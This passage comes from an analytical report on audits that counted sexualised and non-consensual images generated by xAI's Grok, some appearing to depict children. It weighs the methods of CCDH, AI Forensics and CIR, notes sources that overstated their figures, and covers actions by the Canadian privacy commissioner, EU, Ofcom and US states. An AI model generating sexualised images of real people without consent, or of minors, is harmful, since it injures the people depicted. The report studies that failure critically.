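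Some sources changed CCDH's estimates in similar ways. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) described all three million sexualised images as non-consensual. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material were generated and disseminated. CCDH had estimated the number of sexualised images in which the person looked like a child, and sampling error alone means the true number could be 19,000. Cui and colleagues were more careful and reported both numbers as estimates.

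Other reports from the same weeks cover different populations. CIR's *Grok'd* examined 1,625 requests for abusive images and found that 98% of those concerning women were sexualised. This figure cannot be compared with the 41%, 53% or 65%, because CIR had selected abusive requests. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) reports that the hotline's researchers found topless pictures of girls that users of a dark web forum attributed to Grok. This is more serious than most of what the auditors saw on X, but the attribution rests on the users' word and the report gives no indication of scale.

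### Regulators, courts and the companies

Regulators have so far had little need for an exact count. The Privacy Commissioner cited all three audits in June 2026 but took no position on the exact number of images. The finding against X and xAI relied on stronger evidence. The companies did not deny that such images were present, and they acknowledged having no process for obtaining the consent of the people depicted. They argued that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate, but the Commissioner rejected this and concluded that the companies had broken Canadian privacy law. The lack of any consent process is good evidence of a failure by the companies, but it does not show which people had agreed.

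The companies gave the Commissioner no total that could replace the auditors' estimates. X reported that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, based on reports from users in Canada. Because that figure counts only successful complaints from one country, it can't be compared with the estimate of three million. For Grok's own app and website, xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a breakdown.

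The European Commission announced a formal investigation on 26 January, four days after the two larger counts appeared, and said that the risks "seem to have materialised" (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The British media regulator, Ofcom (2026), was still issuing updates on its own Grok investigation in October.

Precise numbers may matter more in the United States. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and Grok's developer under consumer protection laws on 23 November. The suits rely heavily on journalists' investigations. Virginia accuses the companies of misleading the public about their safeguards, which does not require a prevalence estimate. But it also seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation, and the number of violations has yet to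 be proven. Even if the court treated each image as a violation, every objection above would apply to a total extrapolated from a sample. Grok's developer, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, responds that such content has no place on its services and that it acts against users who try to make it.

### Speed and rigour

AI Forensics took three days to get from data to publication, and anyone on X could still ask Grok's account for sexualised images at that point. X restricted the feature three days later. Nobody can show that the audit caused the restriction, since governments and victims were also protesting, but an estimate published in March could not have contributed. Bouchaud called the work a flash report, stated that the collection was not exhaustive and made no claims beyond it, so a check of 100 images was defensible.

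Auditors had to collect the images quickly. By 15 January, only 29% of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. An auditor who began on that date would have missed most of them and might have concluded that the problem was small. Engadget reports that some images remained available at their direct web addresses after the posts were gone.

Better validation would not have taken long. At ten seconds an image, one person can code 500 images in under an hour and a half. That would have reduced the margin of error on AI Forensics' main figure from about 10 percentage points to 4.4, and a second coder would have shown whether two people applied "minimal attire" the same way. The group could still have published its first estimate on 5 January and added the larger check a week later. Instead, its later brief, which covers the situation as of 20 January,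 repeated the 53% and cited the original report for the method.
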